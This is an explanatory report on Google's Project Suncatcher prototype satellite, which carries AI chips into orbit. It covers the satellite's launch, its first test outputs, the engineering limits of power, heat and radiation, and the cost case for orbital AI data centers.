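# Google's Project Suncatcher prototype satellite and the case for AI data centers in orbit

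## The launch and the ideas needed to follow it

Project Suncatcher is Google's research into whether AI data centers could run on sunlight in orbit. Its first satellite lifted off on October 1, 2026 from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, aboard a SpaceX Falcon 9. The satellite is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four of Google's own AI chips. Google developed it with Planet, a San Francisco company that photographs the Earth from orbit. Google calls the satellite MVP, which in software usually stands for "minimum viable product". Travis Beals, the Google senior director who leads the project, called the flight "a very minimal test" of whether the chips can run in space, according to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). Google hopes to keep the satellite working for a year.

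### From a paper to a satellite

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of collecting sunlight above the atmosphere to Isaac Asimov's 1941 short story "Reason". The difficulty has been getting the power to the ground. The Google team proposes putting the computers in orbit with the solar panels and sending down only their results.

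Google made the idea public on November 4, 2025, when it released the paper with a short announcement, *Meet Project Suncatcher, a research moonshot to scale machine learning compute* (2025), and a longer technical summary, *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025). Google had first put its chips in front of a particle accelerator in Davis, California, that February to imitate the radiation in orbit, according to *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket* (Maxwell, 2026), which cites reporting by the New York Times.

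The plan in November 2025 was to launch two satellites by early 2027. They were to test the chips and the ability of two spacecraft "to work in concert", as Planet put it, with a fast data link between them. To get into space sooner, Google first put its chips into a ready-made Planet satellite, which it announced on September 24, 2026, in *Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space* (Beals, 2026). The satellite launched a week later, months ahead of the original date. Testing the link requires two satellites, so it will have to wait for a pair that Google plans to launch in 2027.

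Engineers spent about three weeks checking the satellite's systems. On October 30, Google reported the first answer from an AI model on board, a haiku about being in space (Beals, 2026, *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). The model was Gemma 4, one of a family of Google models that anyone can download (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*).

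### AI chips, training and inference

The chips are Tensor Processing Units, or TPUs, which Google designs for the arithmetic used in AI models. An AI model is in practice a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and running it means repeatedly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does this slowly because it must also handle every other kind of computing. A TPU gives up most of that flexibility to do this one task faster. Nvidia's graphics processors do the same job for much of the industry, and one of them, the H100, is a common unit for measuring computing power.

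An AI data center is one or more buildings that house thousands of such chips, the network connecting them, and the equipment that supplies electricity and removes heat. Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* uses satellite images, permits and public disclosures to estimate that one Google site has 137 megawatts of power for its computers, computing capacity equal to 87,000 H100s, and a cost of $5.2 billion. The site therefore has roughly 1.6 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, whereas the prototype's solar panels generate at most 1 kilowatt for the entire satellite.

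Data centers use their chips for two different tasks. One is training, which produces a model. The chips run the model on a huge number of examples, measure how far its output is from the correct answer, adjust its parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. Training a large model takes thousands of chips and months of continuous work. Each chip handles only part of the job, so the chips must keep exchanging results. In Google's clusters, every chip has a connection of hundreds of gigabits per second for this, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues.

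Inference means using the finished model to answer questions, while its parameters stay fixed. A small model fits on one chip, and two people's questions are usually unrelated, so different chips can answer them without exchanging data.

This matters in orbit because one satellite can do inference, as the haiku showed, but training a large model would take many satellites working as one machine. Radiation can also flip a bit inside a chip and make it return a wrong number without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. During inference, the likely result is one bad answer, but during training the wrong number can get into the model's parameters and affect everything that comes after. Based on their ground tests, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues judge the error rate probably acceptable for inference, and they leave training for further study.

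### An orbit that is almost always in sunlight

Low Earth orbit extends up to about 2,000 km above the ground. Google's design places satellites at about 650 km, where each orbit takes a little over an hour and a half. Higher orbits cost more to reach, and signals take longer to travel to them and back.

Most satellites at that height pass through the Earth's shadow on every orbit and can spend up to about a third of their time in the dark, so they need heavy batteries. A dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit avoids most of this darkness. The orbit is like a hoop around the Earth that passes close to both poles and follows the line between day and night, so its open side faces the Sun. A person standing below the satellite would always be near sunrise or sunset, and the satellite rarely passes into the Earth's shadow.

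The plane of the satellite's orbit has to turn by about one degree a day to keep facing the Sun as the Earth travels around it. The Earth bulges at the equator, and the extra pull of the bulge slowly turns the orbit without using any of the satellite's fuel. At the right combination of height and tilt, the orbit turns at the required rate and makes one full turn a year. If the Earth were a perfect sphere, the orbit would keep pointing the same way relative to the stars. After three months it would be edge-on to the Sun, and the satellite would pass through the Earth's shadow on every lap.

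A sun-synchronous orbit keeps a constant angle to the Sun, but a satellite in one isn't necessarily always in sunlight. Many imaging satellites use sun-synchronous orbits that cross the equator in mid-morning and pass through Earth's shadow on every lap. The dawn-dusk version matters for power because it stays in sunlight nearly all the time, though at 650 km the tilt of Earth's axis still causes short periods of shadow around one of the solstices.

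A solar panel in an orbit that follows the line between day and night can collect up to eight times as much energy in a year as a panel at middle latitudes on the ground, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. Much of the difference arises because panels on the ground produce nothing at night and much less in winter, as Semafor noted when Google announced the project. However, satellites in this orbit are often far from their users, which adds delay for some places on the ground.

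### Heat and weight

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip becomes heat. Data centers on the ground blow air over the hardware or run water past it to carry that heat outside. In orbit, the surrounding vacuum contains almost nothing that could carry the heat away. Although space is cold, the vacuum insulates the hardware, much as a vacuum flask keeps coffee hot.

A satellite can still pump liquid through itself, but this only moves the heat from one part to another. To keep operating, it needs a radiator, a surface that emits heat into space as infrared light. More computing means more heat and, other things being equal, a bigger radiator. The prototype can run a chip for only 15 to 20 minutes before it has to stop. Beals told NPR that the prototype's radiators are already among its heaviest parts.

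Launch customers pay by weight, because a rocket can lift only so much and each kilogram takes up capacity that the launch company could have sold to someone else. Google's prototype flew on Transporter-18, a "rideshare" flight on which many customers split one rocket. The flight carried 130 payloads, according to the launch-tracking website Next Spaceflight. SpaceX sells places on these flights from $350,000, which covers up to 50 kg, or $7,000 per kilogram for a customer who uses the full allowance. A whole Falcon 9 costs $74 million and can lift 22,800 kg to low Earth orbit, so a customer who filled it would pay a little over $3,200 per kilogram. The cost per kilogram is higher for a sun-synchronous orbit, because the rocket can carry less there.

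In orbit, the weight of the panels, radiators and frame adds to the cost of computing, whereas the weight of a cooling plant on the ground hardly matters. Engineers therefore compare designs by mass per kilowatt, the kilograms of satellite they must launch for each kilowatt of power. Google's hopes depend on launch prices falling below $200 per kilogram, which its researchers think could happen by the mid-2030s.

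### Three kinds of computing in space

News reports use "AI in space" for projects that have little in common. The most modest is a satellite that processes its own data. An imaging satellite can take more pictures than it can send down during its short passes over ground stations, so it is useful to have a small onboard chip that discards the cloudy ones, or picks out the ships and sends only those. In June, UCSB (2026) described a related plan, in which the company EarthTraq intended to put an AI chip from Mentium Technologies on each of four satellites so that they could act with less direction from the ground. In these cases the data originate in space, and processing them there saves time and radio capacity but takes no work away from data centers on Earth.

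Flying the kind of chip used in those data centers and running a general-purpose model on it is a larger step. Starcloud, a startup, did this before Google. In November 2025 it launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, which later ran a Google model. NPR calls the model a version of Gemini, but Information Age's *Pings in space* (2026) names Gemma, which is more likely because Gemma is the one outsiders can download and run on their own hardware. Google's "first" is therefore only the first response from a data-center-class TPU in orbit, and Beals worded it that way.

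The prototype has four chips, but its power supply can run only one at a time, so it is comparable to Starcloud's satellite. The haiku is good evidence that a TPU survived the launch and that the satellite could power it, cool it for some minutes and send the answer back to Earth. It does not show whether thousands of chips could work together in orbit for years at a tolerable price, so it does not support Information Age's claim that Google had confirmed the viability of large-scale AI data centers in space.

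Google imagines a full orbital data center as many satellites that share work, each carrying dozens of TPUs and exchanging data with its neighbors by laser. Its paper describes an illustrative cluster of 81 satellites. Some other designs call for a single enormous structure. Google's team prefers many small satellites because people or robots would have to assemble a giant structure in space, and it would have more trouble dodging debris. Nobody has built either kind. Matching the power of the Lancaster site would take 137,000 satellites like the prototype, which is one reason Google expects later satellites to be far larger.

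### Where opinion divides

Google thinks most AI computing might move to orbit in the very long run, though Beals told NPR that he does not expect it to be cheaper there within the next five years. SpaceX, which launched the prototype and is also a competitor, expects to begin deploying computing satellites as early as 2028 and has sought approval for as many as a million, according to Quartz (2026). Skeptics expect most computing to stay on the ground, and the difficulty of repairs in orbit supports their view. Brandon Lucia, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated to NPR that a repair a technician now makes on foot could become ten or even a hundred times as costly and complex in orbit.

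All of these positions are compatible with a chip answering a prompt in orbit, but they differ on what would happen at scale. It is uncertain whether radiators can cool chips that run all day without making the satellites too heavy, and whether the chips can withstand years of radiation. Google's design also needs satellites to fly a few hundred meters apart or less and keep laser beams pointed at one another, and it is uncertain whether such a cluster could train large models or would only be good for inference. Launch prices also have to fall a long way, and much of the gap between Google's timetable and SpaceX's is due to different expectations of how fast they will fall. The electricity and water that orbital data centers would save on the ground also has to be weighed against rocket exhaust and the pollution from satellites that burn up on reentry.

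## The prototype satellite and its test program

### The hardware

Google has described the prototype only in outline. The most important missing figure is its mass, which Google does not seem to have published and which does not appear in press coverage of the launch. The solar panels supply at most 1 kW, so the satellite's mass per kilowatt is at least its total mass in kilograms. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a Starlink v2 mini, the internet satellite that SpaceX launches in large numbers, weighs 575 kg and has panels producing about 28 kW, or roughly 21 kg per kilowatt. Their figures for OneWeb's internet satellites give almost 190 kg per kilowatt. The prototype is the size of a refrigerator and must weigh far more than 21 kg. Its mass per kilowatt is therefore far above the ratio behind Google's most favorable cost estimate, and the satellite cannot be used to work out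 the price of a real orbital data center.

A satellite's bus is the basic spacecraft, which supplies power, points the satellite, communicates with the ground and carries the customer's payload, in this case the TPUs. When Planet joined the project in November 2025, it planned to use the same bus as for Owl, an Earth-observation mission it had recently announced. Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* also reports this plan. Planet could then develop one spacecraft for two programs, and it expected the work for Google to speed up its own plans. However, this plan was for the mission with two linked satellites. Google later decided to fly a ready-made Planet satellite first, and the coverage of the October launch does not identify its bus. The satellite could be an early Owl or an older design.

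The satellite's power system is also a little unclear. Stanciuc reports that Omar Sanseviero, who works on Gemma at Google DeepMind, wrote that the model ran on stored solar energy, so the satellite must have some kind of battery even though it is in nearly constant sunlight.

Reporters give different reasons for the chips' short runs. NPR attributes the limit of 15 minutes to heat. TechCrunch, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Google's First Data Center Satellite Is Online and Writing Poetry* (2026), gives about 20 minutes and attributes the limit to the power a TPU needs. A battery might explain both. If the chip and the rest of the satellite together draw more power than the solar panels produce, the battery makes up the difference until it runs low, while heat builds up around the chip. Either problem could end a run. This is a guess, because the accounts of the flight don't include the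 power draw of the chip and its supporting equipment.

A TPU also needs an ordinary computer, called the host, to load the model, pass in the prompt and collect the answer. For their radiation tests on the ground, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used a Trillium, Google's sixth-generation TPU, with a server containing AMD processors. Google doesn't seem to have confirmed which TPU or host is on the prototype, though it would be natural to fly the same combination, and Information Age names Trillium as the chip for Suncatcher's data centers. The choice of TPU and host affects how far the ground results apply, because a chip's sensitivity to radiation depends partly on the manufacturing process, which changes between generations.

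The satellite cools its chips with heat pipes, loops of pumped fluid and flat radiator panels, according to Information Age. It presumably communicates with the ground by radio, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues considered sufficient for a pilot project. A large orbital data center would eventually need lasers that can reach the ground through the atmosphere. The prototype needs much less bandwidth because Gemma 4 was already on board when the engineers sent their first prompt, so only short pieces of text have to travel between the satellite and the ground, along with the usual commands and instrument readings.

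The prototype's exact orbit is uncertain. Information Age puts its altitude at 800 km, while other reports mention only a low, sun-synchronous orbit. At 800 km, the chips may receive more radiation than at the roughly 650 km in Google's design, since the dose in low Earth orbit generally rises with altitude.

### Planet's job and Google's

Planet, which operates more than 200 satellites according to Information Age, built the prototype, got it working after launch and now controls it. Google supplied the TPUs and the AI model, and its engineers run the tests on them. Beals, whose group at Google is called Paradigms of Intelligence, told NPR that his team is small.

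This arrangement protects the experiment from failures unrelated to AI. If the radio failed or the satellite could no longer point its panels at the Sun, the test would end and Google would learn almost nothing about its chips. Such faults are common enough on new spacecraft that a company without its own fleet has good reason to hire one that has built and flown many satellites.

A successful flight would also partly reflect Planet's experience with satellites. The prototype can show that an experienced satellite company can power one TPU for 15 minutes, but a satellite with dozens of TPUs would need a much more capable bus, and neither Google nor Planet has flown one.

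### Launch, checkout and a haiku

Before launch, engineers shook the satellite along all three axes to simulate the vibration of a rocket (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). They also tested it in a thermal vacuum chamber, a sealed tank that reproduces the airlessness and temperatures of space.

Customers on a rideshare flight pay less but have to share a launch date and general destination that suit the whole group. Google could accept this because it was flying a single satellite. A cluster would be harder to launch this way, since all its satellites have to end up in nearly the same orbit.

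Google announced the launch the same day in a post titled *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (Beals, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cited that post in *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure* and reported that the satellite was operating as expected. Controllers must therefore have made contact early on, although the coverage doesn't give the time of the first signal.

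Planet then spent three weeks checking the satellite, a process called commissioning. Most satellites first have to stop tumbling, open their panels and hold a steady position relative to the Sun. Operators usually check the payload later. That order makes particular sense here because a TPU draws a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat, so a fault in the power or cooling system could damage the satellite soon after the chip is switched on.

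The first prompt went up in the last week of October. Engineers sent it while the satellite was passing over a ground station, and asked Gemma 4 to write a haiku as a TPU orbiting the Earth, according to reporting by The Register that Stanciuc cites. The model answered:

> Blue marble below / Data streams in silent grace / Starlight feeds my core

The poem arrived while the satellite was over Svalbard, a group of Norwegian islands in the Arctic. Svalbard is a popular place for ground stations because a satellite in a near-polar orbit comes within range on almost every lap. The same satellite might come within range of a station near the equator only a few times a day. Each pass lasts roughly ten minutes, and the chip can run only for short periods, so engineers who want a live exchange have to run the chip during a pass. TechCrunch noted that the limit on running time complicates communication.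 Engineers can also send a list of prompts on one pass and collect the answers on a later one, which would be more practical for long tests.

Beals called the haiku the project's "Hello World" milestone, after the simple program that people traditionally write first when learning a programming language. That program prints those two words just to show that everything needed to run a program is working, and the haiku served the same purpose on the satellite.

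The team then asked the model for limericks about space and reports on the satellite's systems. A language model cannot measure a radiator's temperature or a battery's charge, so other software on the satellite has to put the readings into its prompt. Accurate reports would show that the satellite's ordinary computers can pass data to the TPU, which a useful orbital computer has to do, but not that the model can run the satellite.

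A Google spokesperson told TechCrunch that the satellite was working normally. But the haiku required only one TPU, and it is unclear from the coverage whether the engineers had switched on all four.

### What Google and Starcloud were each first to do

Beals claimed "the first-ever AI response from a data center class TPU in orbit". Only Google designs TPUs, so no other company could have done this first without flying Google's hardware. The qualifier "data center class" is necessary because Google has also made small TPUs for devices such as cameras, which do the same kind of arithmetic using far less power.

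Starcloud's H100 was the first AI data center chip to run a general-purpose language model in orbit. That is a more general first than Google's, so Starcloud's flight is the better date for when such hardware began working there. Google's flight added a second chip design, which is useful because a TPU and an H100 could respond differently to radiation.

Some coverage gives both companies too much credit. Information Age describes Starcloud as the first company to put AI into space, but imaging satellites had already carried small AI models for years. Its headline describes Google's satellite as the first AI data center in orbit, and Slashdot's headline calls it a "data center satellite", but the satellite runs only one data center chip, for 20 minutes at a time.

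### What a year in orbit can measure

Before the launch, *Google Plans First Test of AI Chips in Space Under Project Suncatcher* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, said the mission would assess how the hardware withstands the forces of launch, radiation and extreme temperatures. The launch test is largely over, since at least one chip worked afterward. For the rest of the year, Google will study how the TPUs perform under heat and radiation. It does not seem to have published a test schedule or criteria for passing.

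Engineers can look for radiation damage by having the chip repeat a calculation with a known answer many times and counting the wrong results. This is a better test than writing poems, because there is no single correct haiku and nobody would notice if a flipped bit changed one word. Engineers can also test the chip with a language model if they turn off the randomness with which it normally chooses words. The same prompt should then produce the same text every time on the same hardware and software, so they can compare the satellite's answers with those of an identical chip on the ground.

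Google already has suitable programs. In the ground tests, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used one set that wrote patterns into the memory and read them back, another that concentrated on the chip's arithmetic, and a third that ran a complete AI model. Repeating them in orbit would let Google compare the results directly with those from the ground. The team will very likely do something like this, though the published descriptions of the flight aren't detailed enough to confirm it.

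The ground results also give a rough estimate of how many errors to expect in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a well-shielded chip in their planned orbit would absorb about 150 rad a year. In the particle beam, a TPU running a typical AI model made one silent error about every 17 rad. A chip that ran continuously for a year should therefore make about nine.

The prototype's chips will run much less than that. If one of them runs for 20 minutes of each orbit of about 100 minutes, a chip will be on for a fifth of the year, and the expected number of silent errors will fall to about two. The actual number could easily be zero or four by chance. The flight could therefore show that errors are ten times as common as Google predicted, but it can't confirm the prediction with much precision. More running time or more satellites would improve the precision.

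Slow damage from radiation builds up whether a chip is on or off, so all four chips will absorb about a year's worth if the satellite lasts that long. Google has designed around a five-year mission, so this is only a fifth of the dose it has to plan for, and its ground tests went well beyond the full five-year dose. However, the year in orbit is a more realistic test. The ground tests delivered a beam of protons quickly, whereas chips in orbit receive a mixture of particles over a long period while going through repeated temperature changes.

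Those temperature changes result partly from the satellite's own limits. A chip in a data center can stay on for months at a nearly constant temperature, but one that runs on every orbit would warm up and cool down more than 5,000 times a year. The repeated expansion and contraction can crack the tiny joints that connect a chip to its board. The prototype may therefore be harder on its chips than a finished orbital data center would be, but its short runs avoid the problem of removing heat continuously.

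Carrying four chips makes sense even though only one can run at a time, because the test can continue if one fails. Engineers can then check the other three to see whether the failure was a fluke. They could also run one chip heavily and leave another mostly idle, to separate the effects of heavy use from those of being in space. It is unknown whether Google plans to do this.

By the standard of Beals's "very minimal test", the haiku already made the flight mostly a success. A stricter standard would require the chips to keep working for the year, with about as many errors as expected from the ground tests. The coverage through early November includes no error counts, temperatures or total running time, so it is too early to judge the flight by that standard.

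### The pair planned for 2027

Google has split the work of its original two-satellite mission between the prototype and a later pair.

| | Plan of November 2025 | Prototype | Pair planned for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Two | One | Two |
| Launch | By early 2027 | October 1, 2026 | 2027, no month given |
| Bus | Shared with Planet's Owl | Ready-made Planet satellite, type not named | Not confirmed |
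| Solar power | Not given | Up to 1 kW | More than the prototype |
| Laser link | Yes | No | Yes |

The two satellites planned for 2027 appear to be the original mission with a less specific launch date. Flying the prototype early did not bring the laser link forward, and the link may quite possibly reach orbit later than first planned. Information Age reports only one more satellite, which would have to pair with the prototype. NPR and TechCrunch both report two, which is more plausible because no account of the prototype mentions a laser terminal.

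In November 2025, Beals wrote that the original mission would test optical links for "distributed ML tasks", meaning machine learning jobs that several computers share. For example, one satellite could hold the first half of a model and another the second half. The first satellite would run its half and send the intermediate result by laser to the second, which would finish the calculation. This works only if the beam stays on target and the data arrive quickly enough that the second satellite is not idle most of the time.

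According to TechCrunch, launching the pair is the next step if the prototype's TPUs prove capable. This is a fairly weak condition because a full year of tests would end in October 2027, when the new satellites would have to be at least nearly finished to launch before the end of the year. The first few months of results will therefore have the most influence on their design. If the chips make far more errors than expected this winter, engineers may still have time to add shielding or change the software. A problem that appears only after ten months would probably be found too late to fix in the pair before launch.

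Google has not said when, or whether, it would go beyond prototypes to a working system, according to Rojas.

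## Google's case for computing in orbit

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect demand for AI computing to keep growing, and they point out that the Sun is by far the largest source of energy that could power it. They imagine a future in which most AI computing happens in space and work backward to what engineers would have to achieve first. Their intermediate milestone is a system in orbit that performs about as well as a data center on the ground.

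### Growing demand and a very large Sun

The expectation of growth rests partly on a comparison of AI with electricity and the steam engine, which spread into nearly every kind of work. Some recent evidence also supports it. Google cut the energy needed for a query to Gemini, its main AI model, by a factor of 33 in one year, but use of AI products grew even faster, so data centers still needed more energy.

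Van Berkel (2026) notes in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* that the power needed to train the largest models has been growing about 2.2-fold a year. The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Training a large model now takes tens of megawatts. At 2.2-fold a year, in about fifteen years a single training run would need as much electricity as the whole world produces today, so growth will have to slow well before then. Google's long-run case depends on how much it slows, and a few years of data aren't enough to tell.

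The Sun emits 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, more than 100 trillion times humanity's electricity production. This total output is mainly an argument about the far future, because satellites near the Earth can collect only the sunlight that passes near it. Sunlight is hardly scarce on the ground either, since the Earth intercepts at least 45,000 times as much power as humanity generates as electricity. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the dawn-dusk band of low orbits has room for terawatts of computing. Epoch AI estimates that AI now draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, so a few terawatts would be around a hundred times as much.

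That is plenty of room to grow, but it doesn't explain why anyone would go to orbit while there is still desert available for solar panels. Google's reason is that each panel collects much more sunlight in orbit.

### Where the factor of eight comes from

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to every square meter that faces it. Over a year of constant light, a panel receives about 11,900 kilowatt-hours per square meter. An eighth of that is roughly 1,490 kilowatt-hours, or an average of 170 watts around the clock, which is typical of a flat panel at middle latitudes in the United States. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite a US database of solar radiation for the comparison. They do not split the factor into its causes, but a rough division is easy to work out:

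- Night accounts for a factor of two, because any place on Earth spends about half the year in darkness.
- The angle of the light accounts for about another two. The Sun is rarely overhead, and when it is low the same light covers more ground, just as a tilted flashlight makes a longer, dimmer patch.
- Air and weather account for the last two. At a typical mid-latitude site, the atmosphere and its clouds reflect or absorb about half of the remaining light.

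Google says a solar panel in orbit can be up to eight times as productive as one on Earth, but the advantage depends on where the ground panel is and how it is mounted. A panel in a sunny desert, tilted toward the Sun, collects enough extra light to reduce the advantage to about five times, and a motor that turns the panel to follow the Sun reduces it further.

The factor of eight also measures energy per panel, whereas a company cares about energy per dollar. Eight panels on the ground can easily cost less than launching one. But steady power is harder to get on the ground. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume that a Starlink satellite's cells turn 22% of sunlight into electricity. At that efficiency, a continuous kilowatt takes 3.3 square meters of cells in orbit and about 27 at a mid-latitude site. The ground site also needs batteries for nights, and spare panels or another power source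 for cloudy weeks in winter.

A real satellite needs more than the minimum panel area because it must also power its other equipment and its solar cells gradually degrade. Allowing for both, Turyshev (2026) calculates in *Orbital Data Centers* that each kilowatt reaching the chips requires 5.6 square meters of panel. At that rate, a one-gigawatt orbital data center would need 5.6 square kilometers of panels.

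### Moving the computers instead of the power

In 1968 Peter Glaser proposed satellites that would turn sunlight into microwaves and beam them to receivers on the ground. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call this design potentially feasible, but the beam spreads as it travels. From geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, a transmitter one kilometer wide would light up a patch of ground about ten kilometers wide at the microwave frequency designers usually choose. The system also loses energy converting electricity into microwaves and back. A satellite in low orbit would have a tighter beam, but it would pass over any one receiver in minutes.

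Computing in orbit avoids these losses because only data has to travel, and a computation that uses a lot of energy can produce very little data. A written answer of a few hundred words, for example, takes up a few thousand bytes.

Turyshev measures this by communication intensity, the number of bits that cross between space and the ground for each joule of energy the computers use. Turyshev concludes that orbital computing for users on Earth can compete only if its communication intensity is low and it meets several conditions on cost and lifetime. Google's idea therefore suits solving a difficult math problem that has a short answer far better than generating video for viewers on the ground, because all of the video has to be sent down.

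The drawback of this choice is that the chips must also be launched. If the power were beamed to Earth instead, the computers could stay in ordinary buildings, where technicians could reach them and water could cool them.

### Pressure on the ground

Google is spending heavily to keep up with demand for computing on Earth. In May 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected capital spending of $180 billion to $190 billion for the year, more than six times the 2022 figure, NPR reported. In July its parent company, Alphabet, raised the range to $195 billion to $205 billion and said that spending would rise again in 2027, according to S&P Global (2026). About 60% is for servers, and the rest is for data centers and networking equipment. Alphabet is also renting computing capacity from other companies at higher cost because it cannot add its own fast enough. This shortage could be due to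 chips or construction as much as electricity.

Electricity is becoming harder to get in the United States. Turyshev cites estimates that the country's data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 and will use between 325 and 580 by 2028. That is an increase in average power from 20 gigawatts to between 37 and 66. Power companies would have to add between 3.4 and 9.2 gigawatts of average supply every year for data centers alone. The range is wide because forecasters disagree about how many planned data centers companies will build. Bloomberg estimates, as quoted in Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips*, that data centers' share of US electricity use will rise from 5.9% in 2026 to around 12% in 2030 and 20% in 2035.

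The country could generate that much energy over a year, but as Turyshev explains, it is often difficult to deliver it to a particular place by a particular date. A new data center needs a grid connection, transmission lines with spare capacity, power plants that can run when demand peaks, and transformers that may take a long time to arrive. Philip Johnston, who runs Starcloud, claimed in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings* that a new 100-megawatt energy project faces five to ten years of permitting, particularly in North America. His estimate is probably toward the pessimistic end of the range, since he sells orbital computing as the alternative.

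Some companies are building much faster than that. Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected five data centers of a gigawatt or more to come online in 2026, each run by a different company. xAI was aiming to bring the quickest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, to that size in 12 months. A long wait for power is common enough to worry the industry, but a company with money and a good site can still avoid one.

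Local opposition adds to the delay. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and the industry lost nearly all of them. A company that loses in one town can still build in another, but the defeat can waste months of planning and leave fewer places with both willing neighbors and spare electricity.

Google's stated reasons for Suncatcher are the growth of AI, the Sun's energy, and a smaller burden on land and water. It does not present the project as a way to avoid opposition from voters or the limits of the grid. NPR's reporter brought up the opposition to data centers, remarking that orbit has "no protesters", and Rojas linked the flight to shortages of power and land. Both connections are reasonable, and Google's managers must be aware of them. But opposition and shortages are reasons to want more computing capacity within a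 few years, whereas Google is describing something much further off.

### How much cheap sunlight would save

Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data center. Van Berkel estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build and uses about $0.6 billion of electricity a year. Five years of electricity would cost about $3 billion, or 5% to 9% of the construction cost.

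A better comparison spreads the construction cost over the life of the equipment. In Epoch AI's model of a typical one-gigawatt data center in the United States, each billion dollars of servers costs $240 million a year, and each billion dollars of buildings, which last longer, costs $130 million. These yearly costs cover replacement and the return that investors expect on their money. The whole data center comes to about $8.5 billion a year.

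In the model, electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the computers use 71% of their maximum power on average, and cooling and other equipment add 14%. Electricity then costs $0.59 billion a year, or 7% of the total. If companies replace the servers after three years, the yearly total rises to about $13 billion and electricity's share falls below 5%. If the servers last seven years, the share is a little over 8%.

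Other estimates of the electricity bill are higher. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects electricity for a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems to cost roughly $1.3 billion a year, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. With that figure in Epoch AI's model, even free electricity would cut the total cost by only about 14%.

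An orbital data center could also avoid the cost of land, buildings and substations. Estimates of these costs differ widely. In van Berkel's table, computing hardware is only 35–40% of the construction cost and electrical infrastructure is 40–45%, so moving to orbit would have the potential to save a lot. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion, or 68%, going to computing hardware. Figures from the research firm Bernstein in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) give a hardware share of 58%.

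Epoch AI's split is more convincing here. The table lists Epoch AI as one of its sources but shows a much smaller share for hardware than Epoch AI does, and its items add up to more than its stated total.

Epoch AI estimates that everything in a data center other than computing hardware costs about $14 billion per gigawatt, or $1.8 billion a year. Electricity brings that to $2.4 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the data center's yearly cost. Moving to orbit could save at most about that much, and the savings would have to cover the satellites, their launch and their links to the ground. The other three-quarters is mostly the chips and the equipment around them, which cost at least as much in orbit.

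Google's comparison is more favorable to orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that US data centers spend $570 to $3,000 a year on electricity for each kilowatt of computing, and find that launch costs could fall into the same range if launch prices drop to $200 per kilogram. The top of that range assumes electricity at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, three times the average in Epoch AI's model. At Epoch AI's price, electricity for a kilowatt of computing running constantly would cost about $830 a year.

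The comparison also leaves out the cost of building the satellites. Beals wrote in the summary accompanying the paper that the cost of "launching and operating" an orbital data center could be close to the energy costs of one on the ground, but the paper supports this only for launch costs.

### Whether speed matters more than price

Supporters of orbital computing reply that companies care much more about getting power soon than about its price. The cost figures partly support this. At Epoch AI's rate, leaving $30 billion of servers idle for a year for lack of power would cost their owner about $7 billion, twelve times the yearly electricity bill. Paying triple the usual price for electricity for five years would cost an extra $6 billion, so the owner would still save money by avoiding the delay.

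But a company willing to pay triple for electricity has many options on the ground. It can install its own gas turbines, buy large batteries to get through the hours when the grid is full, or build next to a remote solar farm. Epoch AI assumes in its model that all the power comes from the grid, and notes that on-site generation would probably make the facility more expensive. The calculation above suggests that many companies could afford the extra cost. Computing in orbit therefore has to be quicker or cheaper than these options as well as an ordinary grid connection.

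Orbital data centers seem unlikely to be quicker to deploy than ones on the ground this decade. Turyshev estimates that supplying the expected growth in US data centers from 2023 to 2028 would take between 170,000 and 461,000 satellites, each with 100 kilowatts of computing, before counting spares. Starlink, the largest satellite network ever built, has a little over 10,000. Orbital computing could supply a small part of the growth, but how soon depends on rockets and satellite factories.

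Google's timetable further weakens the argument from speed. A company that joined Johnston's queue today and waited the full ten years would get its power in 2036, about when Google's researchers hope launch will be cheap enough. Speed is therefore a better argument for SpaceX and Starcloud, which hope to build sooner, than for Google. Google would need Suncatcher only if electricity on the ground is still scarce after power companies and their suppliers have had a decade to respond.

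### Google's own caution

Google has been fairly open that computing in orbit is a long way off. In a November 2025 summary, Beals concluded only that the idea was "not precluded by fundamental physics or insurmountable economic barriers". Beals compared Suncatcher with Google's quantum computer, begun a decade earlier, and with its self-driving cars, which the company had imagined more than 15 years earlier and which became Waymo's taxi service. Both comparisons imply a wait of ten years or more.

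Beals was just as cautious when the prototype launched, forecasting that computing in orbit would not be cheaper than on Earth within five years. He told NPR that "it doesn't help a lot if this is technically possible" but always too expensive to be practical. He also doesn't expect data centers in space to replace those on the ground any time soon. He thinks some uses will make more sense in orbit and others on Earth, and that the number suited to orbit will grow only gradually.

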